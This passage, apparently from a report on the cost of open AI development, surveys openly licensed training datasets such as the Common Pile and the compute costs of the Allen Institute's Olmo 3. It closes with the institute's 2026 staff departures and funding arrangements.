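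One of the Pile's 22 sources was Books3, a set of about 197,000 books taken from a pirate website. Many developers used it, including Meta for the first version of Llama. In 2023 rights holders had Books3 removed with a takedown notice under US copyright law, and the Pile later went offline. At the $3,000 a book that Anthropic agreed to pay, Books3 would have cost up to $590 million, more than four times all the donations OpenAI's charity had recorded by 2021. Removing the public copy did not undo the training companies had already done with it, so the removal mainly affected people who started later or wanted to repeat earlier experiments.

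LAION-5B caused more serious harm. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022 as a list of more than five billion image links with captions, drawn from Common Crawl. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. Researchers had already found abusive material in a smaller LAION dataset in 2021. In December 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse images. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images so that he did not have to look at them. He identified more than 3,000 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000.

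LAION withdrew the dataset and in 2024 released a version without the links to suspected abuse images. Nobody can check five billion images by hand, so LAION had relied on automatic filters, which missed illegal material. Thiel could find it only because the dataset was public, and outsiders cannot run the same check on a company's private collection. But publication had also spread the links, and LAION could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

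Langlais and colleagues give further examples of sudden removals. The maker of GEITje, a Dutch language model, withdrew it after complaints about its training text, and the MATH benchmark was removed from Hugging Face after a takedown notice. Researchers could no longer repeat work that relied on these resources. Those who lost their investment were often individuals or small research groups.

### What the Common Pile contains

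To avoid another Books3, the Common Pile's makers spent two years collecting text that was in the public domain or under a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. Such licences include Wikipedia's and the common ones for open-source software, but not those that forbid commercial use or altered versions.

The rule was hard to apply because people often repost copyrighted work under a false open licence, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". They left out entire sources whose licence labels they didn't trust, including OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers. For YouTube, they picked more than 2,000 channels by hand and transcribed 470,000 hours of speech. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons notices, then manually checked the 1,000 largest sites, of which 537 passed. On many of the others, the notice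 might have applied only to a single photograph.

A dataset's own licence may not cover its contents. FineWeb and Dolma, two large web collections, carry an open licence that covers the compilation but not the individual pages, which still belong to whoever wrote them. *Dynaword* (2025), a paper on continually updated datasets, warns against mistaking a dataset's licence for a licence to its contents. The Common Pile excludes text written by language models, because no court has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce openly licensed output.

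A public-domain government report may still quote a copyrighted book, and owners can change their licences later. Most people who chose an open licence were not thinking of AI, although the usual licence wording allows use in media not yet invented.

The finished collection has 30 sources. Grouped by type, they come to:

| Type of text | Raw size (GB) | After cleaning (GB) | Share of the training mixture |
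|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 4,775 | 260 | 13% |
| Government and legal documents, including patents | 1,172 | 789 | 9% |
| Wikis | 528 | 71 | 10% |
| Research papers | 371 | 351 | 34% |
| Web pages and news | 261 | 58 | 9% |
| Books out of copyright | 244 | 137 | 2% |
| Online discussions | 165 | 135 | 20% |
| Textbooks and other open-access books | 19 | 16 | 2% |
| Video transcripts and task examples | 29 | 22 | 1% |

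The Common Pile's headline size of eight terabytes is misleading. Nearly two-thirds of it is code, and cleaning removed about 95 per cent of that code. Cleaning left 1.8 terabytes of the whole dataset, or about 460 billion tokens, a thirtieth of what Apertus trained on. Only a small part of what remains is the everyday writing that fills the web.

### How good the Common Pile is

Kandpal and colleagues compared their cleaned mixture with six other datasets. They trained a model of the same size on 28 billion tokens of each, so differences in the results should come mainly from the text. The average scores over seven tests of knowledge and common sense were:

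| Training data | Openly licensed? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| KL3M (mostly government documents) | yes | 36.2 |
| Open License Corpus | mostly | 37.3 |
| Common Corpus | yes | 37.6 |
| The Pile | no | 39.6 |
| Common Pile | yes | 40.8 |
| OSCAR (lightly filtered web text) | no | 40.9 |
| FineWeb (carefully filtered web text) | no | 43.7 |

The Common Pile did better than every other openly licensed dataset and slightly better than the Pile. Common Corpus was at some disadvantage because the tests are in English and much of its text is not. The Common Pile also contains some examples written as tasks, but removing them lowered its score only to 40.0.

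FineWeb's lead comes mostly from everyday knowledge. A model trained on it scored 48.2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, while one trained on the Common Pile scored 39.9. The two scored the same on ARC, a test of school science. HellaSwag favours models trained on personal blogs and text about hobbies and sport, which people rarely publish under open licences. EleutherAI's explanation is that FineWeb's makers started with far more text and could keep only the best. If so, the gap should shrink as more open text appears. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

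Kandpal and colleagues then trained two models of a more practical size. Both versions of Comma have 7 billion parameters. One trained on a trillion tokens, like the first Llama 7B, and the other on two trillion, like Llama 2 7B. The larger run took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $146,000 on rented H100s. Because parameters and tokens match, each Comma model used about as much compute as its Llama counterpart:

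| Test | Llama 7B | Comma 1T | Llama 2 7B | Comma 2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 34.8 | 42.4 | 45.8 | 49.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.5 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 45.8 |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 76.2 | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 77.2 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 72.5 |
| HumanEval (programming, ten attempts) | 19.9 | 36.5 | 26.1 | 44.2 |
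| MBPP (programming, ten attempts) | 27.9 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 41.5 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 53.4 | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.4 |

Comma's higher averages come entirely from the two programming tests. Over the other nine, the first Llama leads by 59.9 to 58.9 and Llama 2 by 62.1 to 60.6. Comma's strength in programming is unsurprising because its training mixture was rich in code and technical discussion. Using open text seems to have lowered the model's general ability by about a point, with large gains in programming and large losses in everyday common sense.

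The Llama models were also old by June 2025. Kandpal and colleagues included Qwen3 8B, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a reference. It averaged 71.3, nearly 14 points more than the better Comma model. Qwen3 had trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Comma 2T, and used about 20 times the compute. The Common Pile could not have supplied a run that long, because Comma 2T already repeated some sources up to 16 times and each further repetition improves a model less.

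### Other openly licensed collections

Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, is a larger alternative, with about two trillion tokens and at least 10 billion in each of nine languages. Much of it is old books and newspapers, official documents and scientific papers. Less than 2 per cent of its pages overlap with a sample of FineWeb's largest sites, so Langlais and colleagues argue that it adds material web crawls miss. Critics question its quality and labels. *Dynaword* describes the scanned text as often questionable, and Kandpal and colleagues object that Common Corpus uses OpenAlex and lacks full licence records for some documents. Langlais and colleagues say they built tools to correct scanning errors and recorded a licence for the vast majority of the corpus.

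MixtureVitae, from September 2025, relaxes the licence rules to get better results. Its 211 billion tokens include government websites without an explicit licence, which its makers consider low-risk, and a lot of model-written text. Nguyen and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from each of several datasets. On average, MixtureVitae clearly beat the Common Pile's training mixture and Common Corpus. Late in training, it overtook FineWeb-Edu and came close to DCLM, another leading web dataset.

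Part of that success comes from including mathematics problems and instructions that developers usually save for post-training. Models trained on MixtureVitae did especially well in mathematics and code, but only matched those trained on the Common Pile on several common-sense tests and did worse at predicting the last word of a passage. MixtureVitae also uses the kind of synthetic text that the Common Pile's makers avoided. Nguyen and colleagues accepted such text only from openly licensed models, but those models may have been trained on unlicensed books and websites.

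Other groups have concentrated on single languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) contains 154.6 billion tokens of German from 41 sources. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) combines 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other pretraining collection contained with English, code, German and Danish from existing collections. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) contains 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, with the rights checked source by source. Each is too small to train a leading model on its own, but could noticeably improve a model trained on little text in that language.

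Finding more open text is partly a record-keeping problem, since libraries often put a book's copyright status in the small print of a website. An EU pilot project, CommonsDB, has built a public register of about 6.5 million works that are free to reuse, according to Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs*. Harvard's Institutional Books collection offers close to a million scanned volumes. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* contrasts the Common Pile, which has no restrictions, with Institutional Books, which treats the collection as a shared resource that needs rules.

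### Why blocking crawlers hurts small teams more

Website owners are closing off text that developers used to take freely. The number of sites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl that Google made in 2019. Sites had fully blocked crawlers from about 5 per cent of its text, and terms of service restricted crawling of 45 per cent. The best-maintained sources were the most likely to be closed off.

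In June 2026, Digital Content Next, a group of American publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop copying their pages and delete protected material from its archive (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*). Publishers have reason to single out Common Crawl because one copy in its archive can reach hundreds of developers who never visit the publisher's site or pay for a licence.

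That is also why such blocks affect small teams most. When a newspaper blocks Common Crawl, everyone who depends on the archive loses access to the newspaper's new articles. A large firm can still negotiate a licence, as Google did with Reddit, or use copies it made earlier. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) also accuse technology companies of sometimes ignoring sites' instructions and disguising where their crawlers come from. A university that publishes its methods, as the Swiss team did, would be caught if it tried this.

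When sites block crawlers, large firms must pay for text that was once free, and a site can block one company's crawler by name while admitting others. But a licence fee of $60 million a year is a small expense for Google and more than most non-profits will ever spend on a model. If the licence is exclusive, a small team cannot buy the text even if it finds the money.

One proposed remedy is public funding. Masanès (2026) reports in *Europe's AI runs on web data it does not control* that six European organisations agreed a declaration in October 2026 asking governments to treat the crawling, storage and indexing of the web as public infrastructure, and that 18 more have since signed. A public crawler would spare small teams the expense of running their own, but it would still need permission from the sites that now refuse Common Crawl.

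### How far open data narrows the gap

Open datasets save small teams a lot of work. Researchers from more than a dozen institutions took two years to build the Common Pile, and anyone can now download it in days. Good data also helps teams get more out of scarce chips. In the controlled comparison, training on the Common Pile gave a score three points higher than training on Common Corpus with the same compute. Many of the projects described so far could not have started without such collections.

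However, Google and OpenAI can use the same files for free. Either can add the Common Pile to its private data, test hundreds of mixtures and train a much larger model on the best one. Open data therefore lets a small team build better models but does little to help it catch up with the firms.

Free text does not reduce the cost of training either. At the prices used earlier, each trillion tokens costs about $73,000 in computing for a model of 7 billion parameters and ten times that for one of 70 billion. A project that can afford to train on only one trillion tokens gains little from having 15 trillion to choose from, except the chance to pick the best. The larger collections, including the Allen Institute's Dolma 3, are useful mainly to groups that already have a lot of compute.

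Openly licensed text is most valuable to projects that want to publish everything. A firm that keeps its training data secret can use scanned books and licensed archives and accept the legal risk, but a non-profit that wants others to check and repeat its work needs text it is allowed to share. The Comma models show that a non-profit can now train a competent small model on such text. Turning that model into a useful assistant requires post-training data, and EleutherAI was still looking for openly licensed examples when it released Comma.

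## What it cost the Allen Institute for AI to build Olmo 3

In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3, a family of models that it had trained through every stage, from web pages to reasoning problems. It also released the data, code and checkpoints for each stage. Unlike the Common Pile, the training data was not limited to openly licensed text. Ai2 staff also published how many GPU-hours the work took, including experiments and failed runs, which developers seldom report.

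The models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. Ai2's launch announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the 32B size as big enough for competitive results but small enough for many people to fine-tune and run. The institute used its base models to make reasoning models, called Think, and models that answer straight away, called Instruct. In December 2025 it released Olmo 3.1, which extended the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning and added a 32B Instruct model.

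### What Dolma 3 contains

Most of Dolma 3, the pretraining data, comes from Common Crawl. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls were reduced to 9.7 billion. Simple rules for removing spam, adult sites, very short pages and text in languages other than English left 38.7 billion. Deleting exact copies cut that to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies brought it below 10 billion. Renting machines to apply the filtering rules cost about $11,300, very little compared with the cost of training.

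The institute also collected 238 million academic PDFs with its own crawler, which identified itself, followed robots.txt files and did not bypass paywalls. The team converted the PDFs to text with software that reads page images, then removed duplicates, poor-quality files and documents that exposed private information, such as bank statements. This left 108 million documents.

All this gave the institute 9.3 trillion tokens, from which it made a training mixture of 5.9 trillion:

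| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8,140 billion | 4,510 billion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Research papers with their typesetting code | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% |
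| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

The mixture contains about three times as much code as the institute had collected, because the model reads the same code repeatedly. The team chose the proportions in three steps:

1. It trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens in different mixtures.
2. For each test, it fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from the proportions of its mixture.
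3. It searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, without repeating any kind of text more than about four to seven times.

By the usual formula, training each tiny model takes 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 23 minutes on one H100. The team typically trained five for every category of text it wanted to balance. The resulting web mixture had far more science and software than the web itself. In a trial with larger models, the mixture improved predictions on 41 of 54 tasks and worsened them on the other 13.

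The team also sorted the web pages in each topic by quality. It discarded the worst 40 per cent and repeated the best 5 per cent up to seven times. In trials with billion-parameter models, this worked better than keeping only the top pages and repeating them all the same number of times.

Dolma 3 is about 13 times the size of the cleaned Common Pile because the institute accepted ordinary web pages, most of which carry no open licence. It therefore took on more legal risk than EleutherAI. It also kept only English web pages, so Dolma 3 lacks the wide language coverage of Apertus.

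### From raw text to long documents

The 7B model trained on the whole mixture, but the institute stopped the 32B model at 5.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP

That is over three times GPT-3's total but a sixth of Apertus 70B's. Grok 4's training run, the largest in Epoch AI's summary, used about 470 times as much compute as Olmo 3's.

At the speed the team measured, 1,960 tokens a second per chip, the 32B run would have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours. It actually occupied the chips for about 980,000, so crashes, restarts and other engineering problems took up roughly a fifth of the time. The later stages were much shorter:

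| Stage | Data for the 32B Think model | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 512 H100s for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days |
| Middle stage | 100 billion tokens, in two parallel runs | 512 H100s per run, about 1.5 days |
| Long documents | 100 billion tokens | 1,024 H100s, about a day |
| Fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples | four runs on 256 H100s each, about two days |
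| Preference training | up to 200,000 pairs of answers | 64 H100s per run, several days with interruptions |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 problems | about five days |

The middle stage used less than 2 per cent as much text as pretraining, but the team chose that text to teach particular skills. About a fifth of it was mathematics and another fifth code. Question-and-answer sets made up 14 per cent, worked reasoning 8 per cent and instructions 6 per cent, and the rest was web pages and PDFs. Language models had written much of this material. The 32B model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7, and its programming average from 29.8 to 39.7.

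To test a possible data source, the team usually mixed 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text and trained a partly finished model on the result. It then compared that model with one trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, it ran 80 such tests on 25 sources and kept five. The team then tested promising sources in the full 100-billion-token mixture, which it revised over five rounds.

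Improving one skill could weaken another. A trial data mixture weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 in mathematics and 65.9 in question answering. The team chose a final mixture that scored 57.3 and 73.1, accepting slightly weaker mathematics for a more balanced model.

The team trained the 32B model through this stage twice, with the text in a different order each time, and averaged the two sets of parameters. The separate models scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, and the averaged model scored 69.7.

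While preparing the data, the team found complete benchmark test sets inside existing public datasets. A model trained on these can score well by memorizing the answers, so the team wrote software to find and remove them. Scores fell on some tests afterward but not others.

The long-document stage raised the amount of text the model could take in at once from 8,192 tokens to 65,536, enough for a short book. About a third of the training text came from long academic PDFs, and for some of these the team had an earlier Olmo model write exercises, such as counting how often a word appeared. The rest repeated material from the middle stage so that the model would not lose its other skills, but its average mathematics score still fell from 69.7 to 61.4.

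### Teaching the model to reason

The institute next fine-tuned the base model on questions paired with complete reasoning and answers. Other developers' models, mainly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, generated most of these answers, so this stage was a form of distillation. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, says in his Interconnects newsletter post *Olmo 3* that both the Think and Instruct models learned this way from a range of open and closed models.

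Training Olmo to copy a stronger model's answers eventually stopped helping. When the team fine-tuned a 7B model further on answers from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. The team then paired each of these answers with a worse one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. Training Olmo to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, a method called direct preference optimisation, raised the average to 72.9. Both experiments used the same good answers, so the improvement must have come from the contrast with the worse ones.

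For reinforcement learning, programs scored the model's attempts at each problem. They compared its mathematical answers with the correct ones, ran tests on its code and checked that it had followed exact instructions. Another language model graded ordinary conversation. The team then calculated how much better or worse each attempt was than the average for the same problem:

A_i = r_i − mean(r)

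Here r_i is the score of attempt i, and A_i determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The team's software discarded such problems and added others until it had a full batch.

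Most of the compute went to generating answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. The 32B run used 160 chips to generate answers and 64 to update the model, and those 64 still spent about three-quarters of their time waiting. Software improvements had already made the process more than three times as fast as the institute's previous system.

The 32B Think model's score on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, rose with each of these stages. It was 66.2 after fine-tuning, 70.7 after preference training and 72.5 after the first round of reinforcement learning. The longer run for Olmo 3.1 raised it to 78.1.

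### The bill for one model

Ettinger and colleagues base their cost estimate for Olmo 3 Think 32B on how long the work occupied the institute's cluster. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model:

56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 chips ≈ 1.38 million GPU-hours

1.38 million × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

The base model took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine. The estimate counts all 1,024 chips throughout, although pretraining used only half of them for the first nine and a half days. At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the cost would be $3.4 million.

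The figure excludes Olmo 3.1, for which the team continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips. That adds about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at $2 an hour. It also excludes the 7B models, the Instruct models and nearly all the earlier experiments. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they spent the 56 days mostly applying a method they had already worked out on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

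### The bill for the whole project

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the experiments too. They wanted to know how much energy the project had used, and two of them, Jacob Morrison and Noah Smith, had also worked on Olmo 3. Their records show 1.49 million GPU-hours for the final runs of all the models and 8.34 million for the whole project. At $2 an hour, that is about $3 million and $16.7 million. The stages compare as follows:

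| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development share | Total cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% | $8.1 million |
| Middle stage, long documents and tests of data mixtures | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% | $5.0 million |
| Fine-tuning | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% | $0.6 million |
| Preference training | 2,000 | 65,000 | 97.1% | $0.1 million |
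| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1,297,000 | 91.8% | $2.8 million |
| All stages | 1,485,000 | 6,850,000 | 82.2% | $16.7 million |

A run counts as final only if it contributed to a released model. When fine-tuning the 32B Think model, for example, the team tried four learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model's parameters. It averaged two of the resulting models and dropped the others. Morrison and colleagues list only those two runs as final, although all four took about the same time.

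Development made up the smallest share of GPU-hours in pretraining because the final runs were so long. The institute still spent more than twice as many GPU-hours on pretraining experiments as on the final runs. In preference training, a final run took only a few hundred GPU-hours, so trying dozens of alternatives took far more GPU-hours than the run that produced the model.

Each additional training stage required more compute, because the team had to find out by experiment which data and settings worked. It could not rely on theory for reinforcement learning in particular, so it had to search for good settings again for each new base model. Evaluation also required compute, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens for each question. It took 10 to 20 per cent of the compute while the team was developing its post-training method on 7B models.

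Development had taken only about half of the compute in the institute's earlier projects, which concentrated on pretraining. Final runs account for a similarly small share of research spending at three AI companies, so the rise to 82 per cent does not mean the institute was unusually wasteful.

Training models to reason accounts for some of the increase. Post-training the final 32B Think model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the 32B Instruct model. Reinforcement learning for the whole project, including experiments, took 1.4 million GPU-hours, more than pretraining the 32B model.

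The institute's 1,024-chip cluster would have taken about 11 months to supply 8.34 million GPU-hours. The chips that OpenAI had for research and training at the end of 2025 could in principle have done the same work in about ten hours. This difference matters most during development, when a team has to wait for each result before deciding what to try next.

### What the $16.7 million leaves out

The institute also used 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, an American government supercomputer, to generate synthetic training data and remove problems that were too easy for reinforcement learning. Frontier has AMD chips instead of Nvidia's, and each chip counts as two GPUs in this total. These hours are not equivalent to H100-hours, so Morrison and colleagues report them separately, and the total cost cannot include them at $2 each.

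Salaries are another large expense. The Olmo 3 paper has more than 60 authors, and Interconnects also mentions numerous support staff. The institute has not published what it paid them for this work. If 60 people had each spent a year on it at a cost of $200,000 per person, the total would be $12 million, nearly three-quarters of the price of the chips.

Morrison and colleagues estimate that the whole project used 12.3 gigawatt-hours of electricity, including the work on Frontier, and caused about 4,250 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, equivalent to those from a year's electricity for 847 American homes. The final training runs accounted for less than a sixth of the emissions.

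Because the institute published its data mixtures, settings and code, a team that wants a similar model could spend closer to $3 million than to $17 million. But a team that wants a different size, language or set of skills will need new experiments, and one that wants to improve on Olmo must pay for its own search for better mixtures and settings.

### How Olmo 3.1 compares with Qwen 3

Qwen 3 32B is the closest open-weight rival, with the same number of parameters. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, six times as many as Olmo's 5.9 trillion. Ettinger and colleagues tested both models under the same conditions. The table gives 11 of the 16 tests in their main comparison:

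| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| HumanEvalPlus (short programs) | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 93.8 | 86.5 |
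| IFBench (following unfamiliar instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of chat answers) | 69.1 | 75.6 |

Olmo averages 75.9 over all 16 tests and Qwen 75.1, but without IFBench, Qwen leads by 77.6 to 76.5. Olmo was trained to follow instructions during reinforcement learning, using rules from IFEval and from a training set made for IFBench. The IFBench test uses different rules, so Olmo must have learned something general, but its instruction-following scores probably reflect that training more than its overall ability.

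AIME has 30 problems a year, so the seven-point lead on the 2025 exam amounts to about two problems. The lead is still unlikely to be luck, because the team averaged 32 attempts. The ten-point deficit on GPQA is larger than the usual variation between runs, which is about 1.5 points. Another table in the paper lists a slightly different GPQA score for Olmo, 56.7, but that difference is also smaller than the deficit.

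Olmo's weakness in science knowledge would be expected of a model trained on much less text. K2-V2, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on more than twice as much text as Olmo and scores 64.0 on GPQA. Ettinger and colleagues offer another explanation for a similar gap between the smaller models, which is that Alibaba distilled its small Qwen models from its largest one.

The saving in training text also depended on models that Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI had paid to train. The institute trained Olmo 3 on answers from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 itself, and used Qwen 3 and OpenAI's models to write some of the text for the middle stage of training. Olmo 3 shows that a non-profit can nearly match a company's model of the same size with far less pretraining, provided that companies have already built good models to learn from.

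Researchers can examine Olmo's training data, an advantage that these scores do not measure. Alibaba did not release Qwen 3 32B's training data or its base model. Some studies suggest that Qwen models' training data included mathematics test questions, which makes it hard to tell how much reinforcement learning improves the models' reasoning. With Olmo, researchers can search the data for such questions and retrain the model without them. The institute's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match parts of the model's answers.

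When Olmo 3.1 came out, another model in its size class, Alibaba's newer Qwen 3 VL 32B Thinking, beat it on 11 of the 16 tests. By December 2026 both Olmo 3.1 and Qwen 3 32B were old models. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, as he left the institute in 2026, that the Olmo models were far from the frontier even for their size, and that fully open methods for post-training were about as far behind as they had ever been and falling further behind.

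### The cost in time

The institute had hoped to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025, so the November launch was four or five months late. Lambert says the delay gave the team a slim chance to train a bigger model. The team took it, and the resulting 32B model became the most important part of the release. But Alibaba had released Qwen 3 in April, so the team was catching up with a model already seven months old.

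Lambert also thinks the institute was "too slow to react to reasoning models". It had already used reinforcement learning with checkable answers in 2024, in an earlier project called Tülu 3, but the team still had to collect suitable problems, run many experiments and build software that could handle very long answers. Its first reinforcement learning run for the 7B Think model took about 15 days. With improved software, the team repeated the run in six.

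A shortage of chips and time also affected the finished models. The team reused the 7B model's mixture of reinforcement-learning problems for the 32B model because it did not have the resources to develop a new one. It ended Olmo 3.1's training after 2,300 steps for lack of compute, while the model was still improving.

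## The Allen Institute for AI after Olmo 3

In March 2026, four months after the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, Microsoft hired the institute's chief executive, a leader of the Olmo project and two other senior colleagues. The institute, a non-profit with about 200 staff, still builds its own models, but its main funder reportedly prefers to pay for practical applications.

### Why the model builders left

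Ali Farhadi, who had run the institute since July 2023, announced on 12 March that he was stepping down. Bill Hilf, its board chair, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Farhadi wanted to do research on the largest models, for which companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donations. He added that the institute would continue with Olmo and had full funding for its 2026 programmes.

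Later that month GeekWire reported that Farhadi was joining Microsoft's Superintelligence team. Three others went too: Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo; Ranjay Krishna, who led the Molmo models, which interpret images as well as text; and Sophie Lebrecht, the former chief operating officer. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna planned to keep their posts at the University of Washington. Nathan Lambert, who had worked on Olmo's post-training, also left the institute in 2026, though not for Microsoft.

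The institute's main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that follows the instructions of Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who started the institute in 2014. The fund had been giving the institute a general sum each year. As a further reason, people familiar with the institute's finances told GeekWire that the fund was switching to proposals for particular projects and would favour uses of AI over open-source models. A spokesperson for the fund said only that its strategies were still under development and that the institute's mission had not changed. If the anonymous accounts are right, anyone who built models at the institute had reason to worry about funding after 2026.

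Hilf's doubts about keeping pace are reasonable. The fund cannot afford to compete with OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, more than the fund's total assets. But the computing for Olmo 3 cost only about 0.5 per cent of those assets, so the fund can afford more projects of that size.

### Pay and chips

The institute pays well by ordinary standards, though as a non-profit it has no shares to offer. Ai2's job advertisement *Lead Technical Program Manager, Robotics* offers a base salary of $159,840 to $239,760, and its *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation* offers $166,000 to $250,000, both with bonuses on top. These are management jobs, so they are weak evidence of what leading researchers earn there.

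Lambert wrote in his farewell post on Interconnects that he had come very close to taking an industry job while deciding what to do next. He described people who had once wanted to be professors and now felt they had to "chase money". He did not blame them, because scientists who want to work for the public good cannot easily get support.

Higher pay might not have kept Farhadi, since he wanted to work at a scale the institute could not provide. Researchers who want to know how very large models behave need an employer that can train such models. Microsoft expected to invest $170 billion in 2026. At that rate, it would invest $152 million, the value of the institute's largest award, about every eight hours.

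Staff outside the leadership also left. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's newest training software. Five of the paper's eleven authors, including Tao, the software's main developer, did the work while at the institute and have since left. Movement in the other direction is rarer, but Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned in 2026 as a research lead.

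Departures also make room for newcomers. Lambert says he was "just about a nobody" when he joined in 2023 and rose quickly partly because more senior scientists had gone to closed laboratories. The institute can therefore replace people, but it keeps paying to train researchers who may spend their most productive years elsewhere. EleutherAI had the same problem when it relied on volunteers.

### The award and the new cluster

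The institute's largest source of money for building models remained in place. Ai2 (2025) announced in August 2025 that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) would provide $75 million and Nvidia $77 million for a five-year project to build open models for scientists. Four universities are taking part. Hajishirzi was one of the project's leaders, but Noah Smith, its principal investigator, stayed.

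According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the project's computing cluster began operating in May 2026. The company Cirrascale runs it, using Nvidia's B300 chips, which are one generation newer than the H100. The announcement doesn't give the number of chips, but Tao and colleagues report runs on up to 512 B300s. Each B300 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so 512 of them equal roughly 1,200 H100s, or about 1/1,500 of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

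The $152 million award comes to about $30 million a year over five years, and the institute shares it with the four universities. The annual amount is less than twice the rental price of Olmo 3's computing. It would not cover the institute's payroll if 200 employees earned $200,000 each, a total of $40 million. At its autumn rate of spending on compute and infrastructure, Anthropic would spend the whole award in about a day and a half.

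Publishing everything requires a lot of storage and bandwidth. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, so a thousand checkpoints need 64 terabytes. In August 2026, Hugging Face roughly tripled the institute's storage to nearly two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) and removed the usual limits on download speed (Ai2, 2026). People had downloaded the institute's models and data more than 50 million times since spring 2024.

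Google is giving the institute about $5 million and another $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn NeuralGCM, Google's AI weather model, into an open tool for projecting the climate five to 50 years ahead (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The institute will add the ocean to the model, try to make it reliable in a warmer world, and publish its training code.

### Firms as donors

Nvidia, Google and Hugging Face all benefit from these gifts. Nvidia gets researchers who write software for its chips. The fastest parts of the institute's new training system use NVSHMEM, Nvidia's library for moving data directly between GPUs, so another team could not simply run them on a rival's hardware. Google gets outside scientists to extend its weather model, and Hugging Face gets a large collection of models and data that brings people to its site.

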